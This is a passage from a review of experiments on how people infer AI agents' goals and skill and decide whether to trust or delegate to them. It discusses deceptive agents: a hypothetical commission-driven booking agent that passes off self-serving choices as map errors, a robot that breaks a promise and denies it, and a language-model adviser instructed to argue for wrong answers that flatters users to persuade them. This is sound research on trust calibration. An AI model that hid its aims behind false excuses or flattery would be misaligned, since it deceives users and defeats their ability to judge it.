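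| Actual drone | Chose "high skill, risk-taking" | Chose "high skill, cautious" | Chose "low skill, risk-taking" | Chose "low skill, cautious" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High skill, risk-taking | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| High skill, cautious | 25% | 57.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Low skill, risk-taking | 12.5% | 7.5% | 70% | 10% |
| Low skill, cautious | 10% | 22.5% | 15% | 52.5% |

Averaged over the four drones, 61% of people correctly identified both their drone's attitude to risk and its skill, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The other 39% got at least one wrong, even after five rounds of a simple task with only two kinds of goal to tell apart. Overall, 76% got the attitude to risk right and 79% got the skill right.

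The cautious, low-skill drone was the hardest to identify, and much harder for people who thought a human was steering it. Only 25% of that group picked the right description, which is no better than chance, while 52.5% thought it was cautious and highly skilled. So 77.5% of the group correctly called it cautious, but most of those people overestimated its skill.

Xie and colleagues point out that this drone tended to choose the safer option and so succeeded more often, and that participants had no other drone to compare it with. A low-skill drone that always flies to clear sites will succeed two times out of three, and nobody will see it fail in a storm. Inverse planning, described in the previous section, needs an assumption about an agent's skill to infer its goal, but here the drone's goal also determined what evidence of its skill participants saw. A booking agent that only handles large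 cities could look capable for the same reason.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the two judgements carry over to new tasks by taking the difference between a person's ratings in one task and in another. A small difference means that the judgement carried over. Ratings of skill changed by 0.14 from searching to mapping, which needs the same skill, and by 0.17 from searching to fire-fighting, which doesn't. For appetite for risk the order reversed, as they had predicted: 0.16 from searching to fire-fighting, where risk matters again, and 0.22 from searching to mapping, where it doesn't. (One sentence in the paper words this second result backwards, but the numbers are clear.)

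This is some of the study's best evidence that people form separate beliefs about skill and goals, because a single overall impression would not carry over in opposite patterns. But the gaps are small, and the experimenters adapted the wording of their questions to each task, which might explain part of them.

### From reading the goal to handing over control

Reported trust was positively associated with both inferred capability and inferred intention. In a regression on ratings from all three tasks, the coefficient was 0.42 for capability and 0.18 for intention. If one participant rated the drone's skill 10 points higher out of 100 than another did, their trust would be about 4 points higher. A rating 10 points higher for the drone's appetite for risk would correspond to about 2 points more trust.

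The 0.18 means that people put more trust in drones they saw as risk-taking, whatever their own taste for risk, so it should not be read as the effect of shared goals. The wording of the question may partly explain the result. Participants had to say whether the drone "attempts to find a higher number of targets by choosing the riskier option", and someone could agree because they admired its effort.

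Participants delegated more often when the drone seemed to share their goals. The model of these decisions includes whether the participant would have chosen the riskier option (or, in mapping, the more accurate one), and the effect of inferred intention depended strongly on this preference, with an interaction coefficient of 3.99. For people who preferred the safer location, the coefficient on inferred risk appetite was −1.80, so they let the drone decide less often the more reckless it seemed. For people who preferred the riskier location, it was −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19, so they let a bolder drone decide more often.

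The risk ratings of the risk-taking and cautious drones differed by 0.24 on average. By these coefficients, a gap that large raises the odds of delegating by about 70% for someone who prefers the risky option and lowers them by about 35% for someone who prefers the safe one. The corresponding gap in rated skill raises the odds by about 24%.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see how much worse it fitted. They measured fit with the AIC, which penalises extra terms and is better when lower; differences above 10 usually count as large. Removing inferred intention raised the AIC by 83.6, and removing inferred capability raised it by 39.3. A model with only overall reported trust had an AIC 82.0 higher than the full model, which suggests that reported trust is a poor substitute for people's beliefs about the drone's intention.

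The order of questions weakens this evidence. Participants rated the drone after each decision, so those who had just let it fly may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. The experimenters randomly assigned the drones but not participants' beliefs about them. They also asked everyone to predict the drone's choice immediately before deciding whether to delegate. This strongly prompts people to think about the drone's goals, which users might not do otherwise.

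People who believed they were working with a human reported more trust and thought the other player's aims were closer to their own, but they did not delegate significantly more often. Everett and colleagues describe the same difference between reported trust and behaviour in research on moral advice.

The laboratory behind the drone study later used a physical robot. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had 28 people work through a shopping list with it. The person knew the list but couldn't tell the robot what was on it. The robot inferred the list from what the person did, and could deliberately fail to pick up an item to show that it was beyond its ability. Teams earned more with this method, and Lee and colleagues found some evidence of higher trust. But people learned about the robot's skill rather than its goals, while the robot inferred theirs.

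### When skill counts against an agent

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) examined a sharper conflict than a difference in taste for risk, using agents whose goals could cost the participant money. In its game, Coins, two players share a small room where coins appear in two colours, one assigned to each player. Under the standard rules, a player earns a point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Collecting every coin always earns a player more in the short run, but the pair scores highest if each player collects only their own colour.

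McKee and colleagues trained two agents to value only their own points and two to value the other player's points as well. They then made one agent in each pair clumsy by replacing half of its moves. After a one-minute round, participants rated how "competent" and "intelligent" the agent was, and how "warm" and "well-intentioned" it was. The researchers combined the last two ratings into a warmth score, which is close to what this literature calls inferred goal alignment. Participants rated the agents that valued the other player's points as much warmer, and the agents whose moves were not replaced as more competent, so they could detect both differences from behaviour alone.

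In two studies, with 101 and 99 people, participants played with all four agents and said which they preferred. In a third, 301 people each played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Points were worth real money, so this choice had small financial consequences.

Each step up in rated warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing to play with the agent again (an odds ratio of 2.10). Participants' ratings of the agent's warmth and competence together accounted for about 24% of the variation in these choices, compared with 19% for which agent they had actually played with and 10% for their own score.

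Nearly all of this came from warmth. In the first two studies, the more competent participants thought an agent was, the less they liked it, with odds ratios of 0.78 and 0.81. In the third, competence had no clear link with the choice, although McKee and colleagues report that the warmth and competence ratings both predicted it once the statistical model also included the score.

This result was unexpected, and its explanation remains open. People may welcome skill only in an agent with the right goal. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, just as a traveller would rather have a commission-driven agent that is bad at steering people to the wrong hotel. But some participants also wrote that clumsy or generous agents were easy to take coins from, and a person might enjoy playing with an agent for that reason. The combined estimate can't separate these two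 explanations.

The written comments also show people attributing motives to an agent that it didn't have. One participant complained that a selfish agent was "being hateful and mean to me". The agent gave no weight to the other player's points, so it had no more reason to hurt the participant than to help. The participant was right that its goals were opposed to theirs in practice, but mistook its indifference for malice. Losing points may have biased them toward this interpretation, an effect that experiments on outcomes and blame test directly.

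The third study is a stronger test than a questionnaire because people acted on their impressions. But they didn't delegate anything. Someone who plays another round with an agent still controls their own moves and can defend themselves against it.

### Agents that match the user's values

If people respond to an agent's goals, changing the goals to suit the user should raise trust even when skill stays the same. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this in two experiments with students, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each student guided a simulated soldier through 40 buildings that might hide gunmen. Software gave the chance of a threat in each building and recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or walking straight in. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, and a soldier who met a gunman without it lost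 five points of health. The students decided for themselves how to weigh time against health.

Every student worked with three versions of the software. One assumed that the student's priorities were the same as its own. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices but kept pursuing its own. A third estimated the student's priorities and adopted them.

In the experiment where the software started with no information about people's preferences, 24 students reported average trust of 0.65 in the version that adopted their priorities, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. They took its recommendation in about 36 of 40 buildings, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. In the other experiment, with 30 students, the software started from a good estimate based on earlier participants. Students then trusted all three versions about equally and followed each one's recommendations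 in 35 or 36 buildings. They said they were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable.

Goal alignment clearly made a difference here, but students may not have been thinking about goals. Nobody asked them what they believed the software was trying to do. A student who noticed that it kept recommending things they didn't want to do would trust it less, even without thinking about why it did so. The number of recommendations followed is also a weak measure of reliance, since a student who would have sent in the robot anyway counts as following advice to send it in. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in team performance in either experiment.

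Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report on the same 24 students again, so their user study is not a replication. They attribute the similar team performance to the information on screen, which was usually enough for the students to decide on their own. They also add a simulation, in which mismatched priorities reduced trust in the software mainly when threats were common. Reckless advice to walk straight in seldom does visible harm when 30% of buildings contain a threat, but it often does when 70% do. This resembles the hotel case, where the traveller can't tell a commission-driven agent from a faithful one until the commission conflicts with the traveller's interests.

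Bhat and colleagues programmed the simulated people's trust in the software to rise or fall according to whether each recommendation had a good result by the person's own standards. When both the person and the software were extremely cautious, trust was low even though their priorities matched, because the armoured robot so often turned out to have been unnecessary. A person who judges an agent only by outcomes can therefore distrust it even when its goals match their own.

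Giving an agent the right values is not enough if people don't recognise them. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra (2024) used a questionnaire to rank ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, for each of 89 people. Five agents then advised each person on how to rescue a hostage from a building. All five had found traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they were equally well informed. The rest of their advice reflected different values, ranging from the person's two highest-ranked values to the two lowest.

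The manipulation failed. Participants rated the agent built on their third- and fourth-ranked values as more like them than the agent built on their first and second. Mehrotra suspects this happened because security matters more in a hostage rescue than a general questionnaire can capture, and because participants did not always recognize the values that the writers had put into the advice.

Because the manipulation failed, the study shows only a correlation. The more similar people thought an agent's values were to their own, the more they trusted it (a rank correlation of 0.46), and over 72% chose to take the agent they had rated highest into the building. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values. But the same people gave both ratings one after the other, so anyone who liked an agent's advice for some other reason could have rated it higher on both. The failed manipulation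 also shows that the values people infer from a few sentences can easily differ from the ones the agent was meant to express.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* that telling people an agent's values can change how much they rely on it. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal pieces, on topics such as a favourite food or holiday, with an AI system that suggested text. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers made by asking the language model GPT-4o 15 survey questions. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the final essay that came from the AI by an average of 20%.

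This measures behaviour in a real writing task, which most of this research does not do. It is less useful as evidence that people responded to the AI's goals, because Gao and colleagues checked the suggestions and found that most were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. Participants used the AI less because of a description that had little to do with the help they received. Their reliance was therefore not calibrated, though using the AI less may be good for someone who wants an essay in their own voice.

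### Asking for advice and letting an agent act

An agent can agree with a user by reaching the decision the user would reach or by reasoning from what the user cares about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots.

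One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, going to the party fits their values better. The fully matched advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. The advisor that matched only the decision also recommended the party, but because going would be good for the person's reputation. The advisor that matched only the reasons recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend includes not overstretching oneself.

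When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, 31% to the fully matched advisor, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear the alternative argued for in terms they accept. But the researchers inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would really do, so the result may instead reflect that some participants preferred to stay at home all along.

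This result casts doubt on the hope that people will use an agent's reasons to detect its goals. The most popular advisor appealed to people's values to recommend the option that went against them. A booking agent driven by commission could likewise tell a traveller that they should take the chain hotel because they care about sleep. Park's chatbots had no hidden aims, so this study can't show how often people would be misled this way. Measuring that would require experiments on agents that serve someone other than the user.

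Participants then considered the same three advisors for new tasks, without seeing what each would say. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the cleanest because both used the same six tasks, including replying to a hostile public comment and screening job candidates. The drafting tasks were different.

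People often declined to let even the fully matched advisor act for them, though it shared their values and made the same decisions they did. Among those who did pick an advisor for the new tasks, preferences shifted by about 13 percentage points from the reasons-only advisor towards the fully matched one. This fits the idea that people care more about an agent's decisions when it might carry them out. But the added autonomy may not be the cause, because no advisor had a significant lead in the new tasks and participants could no longer see any replies.

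All of these choices were hypothetical, and no chatbot actually sent a message or rejected a candidate. A person who refuses to delegate in a survey might still delegate when busy, or might be more careful when a real job applicant could suffer. Park and colleagues also didn't vary the advisors' skill, so some of the people who refused may have doubted that a chatbot could do the job at all, whatever its values.

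### Whether the reliance was right

An agent that shares its user's goals can still be the wrong one to rely on. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows formally that it can make sense to delegate to a misaligned agent that is capable enough, particularly one that can do things a better-aligned agent can't. A user needs near-perfect alignment only when handing over every possible decision.

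The same holds in the hotel example. A commission-driven agent with a conflict of interest in one booking out of five picks the traveller's best hotel 76% of the time. That makes it a better choice than a perfectly faithful agent that does so only 65% of the time, at least for a traveller who can't tell which bookings involve a conflict. A traveller who can tell does better still by using the commission-driven agent for the four bookings without a conflict and choosing the fifth hotel themselves, which requires judging both the agent's goal and its skill accurately.

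By this standard, a finding that people prefer agents with matching goals doesn't show that they rely on those agents well. The drone experiment comes closest to a proper test, because Xie and colleagues knew each drone's success rates and its rule for choosing in the search task. For each of those five rounds, they could calculate whether a participant would have gained by giving up three points to take over. They could also check whether participants who had read the drone correctly made better decisions than those who hadn't. They report how beliefs about the drone predicted delegation, but they don't report either of these results.

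Another missing comparison is between failures that do the same damage for different reasons. Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, proposed one for a search-and-rescue task, in which a robot would let its partner down equally through poor performance or a moral violation. A person who judges the robot only by its results should react the same way to both. In the hotel case, one agent would cost the traveller an extra 80 euros by misreading a map, and another would cost them the same amount by favouring a chain. The experimenter would then have to let the traveller choose, with their own money, which agent makes the next booking.

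## Experiments on outcomes, feedback and blame

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) compared a robot's mistake with a deliberate betrayal that did people the same harm. Eighty-two people played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it. Some participants heard "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and others heard "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

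In the next round the participants got a power-up of their own. They could freeze Echo or blast asteroids. Blasting earned them about 90 points on average and freezing only 58, so revenge had a price. These are the shares who froze the robot at this first chance:

| What Echo said on breaking its promise | Echo then apologised | Echo then denied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
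| It was pleased | 30% | 60% |

Of the participants, 45% retaliated against the gleeful robot and 21% against the clumsy one. The reason for the harm mattered at first, but the difference had gone by the participants' second and third power-ups. Answers to the trust questionnaire after the game did not closely match behaviour either. Trust was highest when Echo had apologised for a slip (3.5 out of 7), but people who had met the gleeful robot that denied everything did not report significantly less trust than the other groups, although 60% of them had retaliated. Freezing an opponent is also a punishment, which is different from declining to rely on it.

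Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, put people in a more dependent position. In a computer game, 44 students scouted two areas for enemy troops, following a partner who could detect explosives. For half of them the partner was a human soldier and for the other half a four-legged robot. On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, harmlessly. The partner later explained it either as an error (its sensor was too weak) or as a choice (it had taken the quickest route because they were losing time). Every student heard one explanation on each mission. They rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points:

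| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The middle column shows ratings after the explosion but before anyone had given a reason for it. Ratings of the partner's benevolence had already fallen by 0.7 or 0.8 points, so the bad result alone made the partner seem less well-meaning. The error explanation then fully reversed this drop, while the choice explanation lowered the ratings further.

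The two explanations differed in more than the reason given. Only the error version admitted fault, with the words "I failed to advise you correctly", which may have worked as an apology. Some students blamed the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Students liked the partner less when it had chosen the risk, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

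Both studies show that an agent can gain a lot from the right excuse. A booking agent that chose a traveller's hotel for the commission could falsely say that it had misread the map. Sebo and colleagues warn that a robot that passes off a failure of integrity as a mistake may mislead people about its intentions. They also cite research on people in which a denial later exposed as a lie damaged trust more than an apology would have.

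Much of the work on repairing trust covers only failures of skill, so it can't address this problem. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed 64 civilians and 65 military participants videos of a house search in which a drone gave wrong advice once. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was. Civilians' trust also fell less when the wrong advice had come with a measure of uncertainty, and recovered more if the drone apologised. The military group showed neither effect. The drone's goals never conflicted with the viewer's, so the results concern how people forgive incompetence.

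### Whether people judge machines only by results

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This well-known finding suggests that people would not be expected to care about a robot's reasons at all. The researchers gave 5,904 people in the United States written scenarios about matters such as physical harm, discrimination and surveillance. They randomly assigned each reader to a version in which either a person or a machine carried out the action.

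In their statistical model, people judge machines more harshly as perceived harm increases, but judge humans according to perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention. If a person does serious harm unintentionally, the product is zero and the model predicts little blame, whereas a machine would still get the full blame for the harm. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* uses this to explain why people are harder on machines after accidents.

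In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Hidalgo and colleagues also apply the principle to a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues about a runaway trolley. People expected a robot to divert the trolley, sacrificing one person to save four, and judged a human less severely than a robot for not pulling the lever. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been chance. The difference was stronger in a version where the person on the track was a relative of whoever controlled the lever.

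Kox and colleagues expected the reason for a failure to matter less when the partner was a robot than when it was human, but students responded to the reason for the explosion in the same way for both. With 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and both partners were characters on a screen. But the explanation clearly affected how people saw the robot, which suggests that they don't judge AI agents purely by results. A booking agent's commission may therefore count against it even when the rooms are good.

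The two results may be compatible. Hidalgo and colleagues also found that readers attributed either a lot of intention or very little to humans, while their ratings of machines clustered in a narrow range. If nearly every machine gets about the same rating for intention, intention can't explain much of the difference between one judgement and another, even if readers would consider it when they had evidence of it. Kox's robot provided such evidence by stating its priorities. Hidalgo's readers were also bystanders, whereas Kox's participants followed a robot through a minefield. Hidalgo and colleagues chose written scenarios partly because people would often encounter robots through news stories.

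### Good results make a robot look kind

Often nobody explains an agent's failure, so users have to judge the agent by outcomes. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyses two experiments in which this seems to have misled people. Participants searched simulated buildings with a robot that went in first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear killed the player's character, but the scoring also rewarded speed. A fixed script determined the robot's sensor readings and advice, so everyone who worked with the same version of the robot saw the same mistakes. Their results differed only because they followed different pieces of advice.

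The first experiment had 24 buildings, and its robots were right either always or 80% of the time. The second had 45 buildings, and its robots differed in how much they explained. Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on ability, benevolence and integrity, with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare". Gurney and colleagues then fitted this model to each rating:

rating = constant + b₁ × share of correct choices + b₂ × share of advice followed + effect of robot version

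The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in rating between someone who got every choice right and someone who got every choice wrong:

| Rating | b₁, first experiment | b₁, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 0.12 (not significant) | 3.03 |
| Benevolence | 3.02 | 4.52 |
| Integrity | 1.91 | −0.71 (not significant) |

Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (199 people) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people). Five more lucky choices would therefore go with a rating at least half a point higher. The benevolence result is the firmest because it appears in both experiments. Integrity ratings rose with success only in the first experiment, on a scale cut down to three statements. Only 78 people in that experiment completed the questions about ability, too few for a clear answer.

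Gurney and colleagues argue that participants used irrelevant information, perhaps their mood after doing well or a wish to blame the robot for their own mistakes. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by someone's character when the situation caused them.

The figures are also consistent with a less harsh reading. If two people follow equal amounts of the same scripted advice and one makes more correct choices, that person must have followed more right advice and less wrong advice. Together, the coefficients b₁ and b₂ therefore give a separate estimate for each kind of advice. In the second experiment, where b₂ for benevolence was −5.21, each piece of wrong advice that a person followed went with a rating about 0.22 points lower, and each piece of right advice with almost no change. In the first experiment, the rating was about 0.17 points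 lower for each piece of wrong advice followed and 0.08 higher for each piece of right advice. These estimates are rough because both coefficients have wide margins of error, but they suggest that people thought the robot less caring if they had acted on its mistakes than if they had seen the same mistakes and ignored them. Resenting advice that got one killed is understandable, but it is a poor guide to the robot's goal, which was the same for everyone.

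These findings are correlational. The experiments were designed to study explanations and compliance, and they randomly assigned the robot's version but not how well people did. Participants who listened carefully to the robot's explanations may have chosen better and also liked it more. In the first experiment, people rated the robot after each of three missions and the analysis averages those ratings, so the correlation could also reflect early dislike of the robot leading to poor choices later. Gurney and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep everyone's performance equal and put some participants in a good mood and others in a bad one.

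### Telling a bad adviser from a conversation

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled the agent's record and varied whether people could see it. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text chat and could change their answers. The adviser was a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

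In three of the experiments, all with students, the adviser won people over in the fifth conversation this often:

| Experiment and last question | Right answer shown after each chat? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
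| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had misled them four times, although it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of the answer. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. The third experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback was responsible, because the researchers assigned it at random.

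People had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the model persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But people who resisted a false claim didn't become warier of the adviser that made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

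Conversation alone gave participants some weak signs of the adviser's aim. Those without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one in the third experiment, but not in the second. Suspicion didn't lead to less reliance in either experiment. Flattery may have helped to hide the aim, since a model that flattered people in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't vary the flattery.

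Even people who knew that the adviser was wrong had trouble working out why. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong adviser, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Participants seem to have missed that four straight errors pointed towards either a shared misconception or a deliberate aim, since an adviser that knew nothing and guessed between two answers would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong all four times. The distinction matters in practice because people who realise that an adviser always argues for the wrong answer can get a two-answer question right by choosing the other answer, whereas advice from an ignorant adviser doesn't help them.

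Feedback also made people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen the adviser proved right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. The figure was 38% among people whose adviser had the same record but who never saw it confirmed. The adviser had been instructed throughout to persuade people of an assigned answer, which happened to be true in the first four conversations, so people could not infer its aim from those successes.

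Participants may not have been thinking about the adviser's aims. Some of them got only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the message when its source had always been right and 6% when its source had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues note that this pattern fits a simple kind of learning in which people treat the source as a cue that is usually right or usually wrong.

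The fourth experiment compared models with human advisers and again gave everyone feedback. Across all five conversations, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In the last conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded 90% and one with a mixed record 55%. Human advisers persuaded 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one, a difference small enough to be chance.

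The result is weak evidence that people hold machines to their record and make allowances for humans, as Hidalgo's principle would suggest. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had been given an answer to defend, and they often defended it badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. A good record may not have helped them because their explanations undermined it. Participants also didn't know which kind of adviser they had. They almost always recognised the model as an AI, but about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI too.

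Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations with the adviser, so people with more at stake might be harder to mislead. But the participants' feedback was unusually clear. Someone who takes an AI system's advice on a job application may wait weeks for the result and never learn whether the advice was to blame.

### Carrying a belief into the next task

People commonly use one AI system for many tasks, and what they conclude in one can affect whether they delegate in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did three tasks with the same simulated assistant, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten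 rounds per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or 4 in an alternative analysis. Within a task they learned in the right direction but slowly. Biswas and colleagues measured this against the step that Bayes' rule prescribes:

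change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, and n₀ is how many earlier answers the person's starting belief is worth. If someone starts at 60% with a belief worth nine answers and the AI gets the first one wrong, the belief should fall by 0.6/10, or 6 percentage points. Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as they should have. The researchers had worked out n₀ from participants' own predictions of how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so participants changed their beliefs less than their own predictions implied.

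Those beliefs then influenced whether participants delegated to the AI. With self-confidence held equal, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%. Ten points more self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time and a system that does well at one task may also do well at another. The case for carrying over beliefs about goals is stronger still, and participants in the experiment by Xie and colleagues did carry over their beliefs about how much risk a drone would take. Biswas and colleagues asked only about accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether beliefs about goals carry over in the same way or change as slowly. If they do change as slowly, a traveller who should drop from 80% to 33% sure that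 an agent is aligned after it makes a wrong pick in a conflict case would drop only to about 57%, and would probably keep using it.

### When results correct a wrong belief about the goal

Results can correct a mistaken belief about an agent's goal if the user promptly learns whether the agent was right and a faithful agent would have acted differently in that case. Jones's participants became more cautious only when they had prompt feedback. But users can become more cautious without understanding the agent's goal, because repeated failures are also consistent with an agent that is trying hard but isn't very good. To tell whether an agent has a different goal or is just unskilled, users need to look at whom its errors benefit, as in the hotel calculation.

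Successes are more likely than failures to entrench a mistaken view of an agent's goal. When the agent's interests coincide with the user's, a success doesn't reveal which interests the agent is serving. The user may also credit a self-serving agent with kindness for results that came from the user's own good choices. If the agent later fails, it can blame a weak sensor or an out-of-date web page, and the students in Kox's experiment readily forgave that kind of failure.

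Mistaken suspicion can also reinforce itself. Someone who doubts a faithful agent may ignore its good advice, do worse as a result and trust it even less. Gurney and colleagues suggest this cycle could occur, though their data can't show that it does. More feedback would help this user only if it showed what would have happened had they followed the advice. Biswas's participants saw the AI's answer even when they chose to answer themselves, so they could keep learning about an assistant they weren't using. A traveller who has gone back to booking by hand doesn't see what the agent would have booked.

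## Experiments and brain recordings on seeing a mind in the machine

Users who get little feedback on an agent may judge it by what kind of thing they think it is. For example, one traveller may see a booking agent as a program that ranks hotels, while another thinks it understands her and wants her to sleep well. We might expect the second traveller to trust it more.

How much mind people attribute to an agent is separate from how accurately they read it. A traveller who sees the agent as a mindless sorting program, set up to favour hotels that pay commission, may be right about its goal, while one who sees it as a considerate companion may be wrong. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats whether attributions of mind are well-grounded as an open scientific question. It warns that systems that lead users to falsely attribute mental states to them may also lead those users to misplace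 their trust.

### Intelligence and feeling

When psychologists ask people to rate the minds of animals, babies and machines, the answers usually vary along two dimensions, the ability to reason and plan and the ability to feel sensations and emotions. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined how each relates to reliance. They asked 410 adults in the United States to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for the ten states they grouped as intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and 12 for the ten they grouped as experience, such as fear and happiness. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest rating.

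The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice differed from their answers on 39% of questions, and they changed their answer on 58% of those.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched to its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no experience to it, people whose intelligence rating was 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT, such as feelings, took its advice less often, though this relation was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, and that a capacity for emotion might matter more if the advice concerned relationships or mental health.

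People who thought ChatGPT more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. They did report trusting ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so a survey alone would have suggested that people who see a conscious mind in an AI rely on it more.

The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, not from ChatGPT, and each participant saw one person's answers. Those answers were right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as participants' own first answers, and switching left overall accuracy unchanged. So people who thought their adviser was highly intelligent followed its advice more but didn't benefit. Participants who got better advice didn't follow it more often, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which answers were right.

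The study is correlational, so a general liking for technology could explain both the high ratings and the switching. It also leaves out goals, since none of the 20 mental states concerns whose interests ChatGPT serves. A booking agent that works for commissions could score as high on planning and reasoning as one that serves the user.

### Machines, tools and companions

Researchers have to change what people believe about an AI to get closer to cause and effect. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people different beliefs about the same conversational AI before they used it, and this changed how trustworthy it seemed to them.

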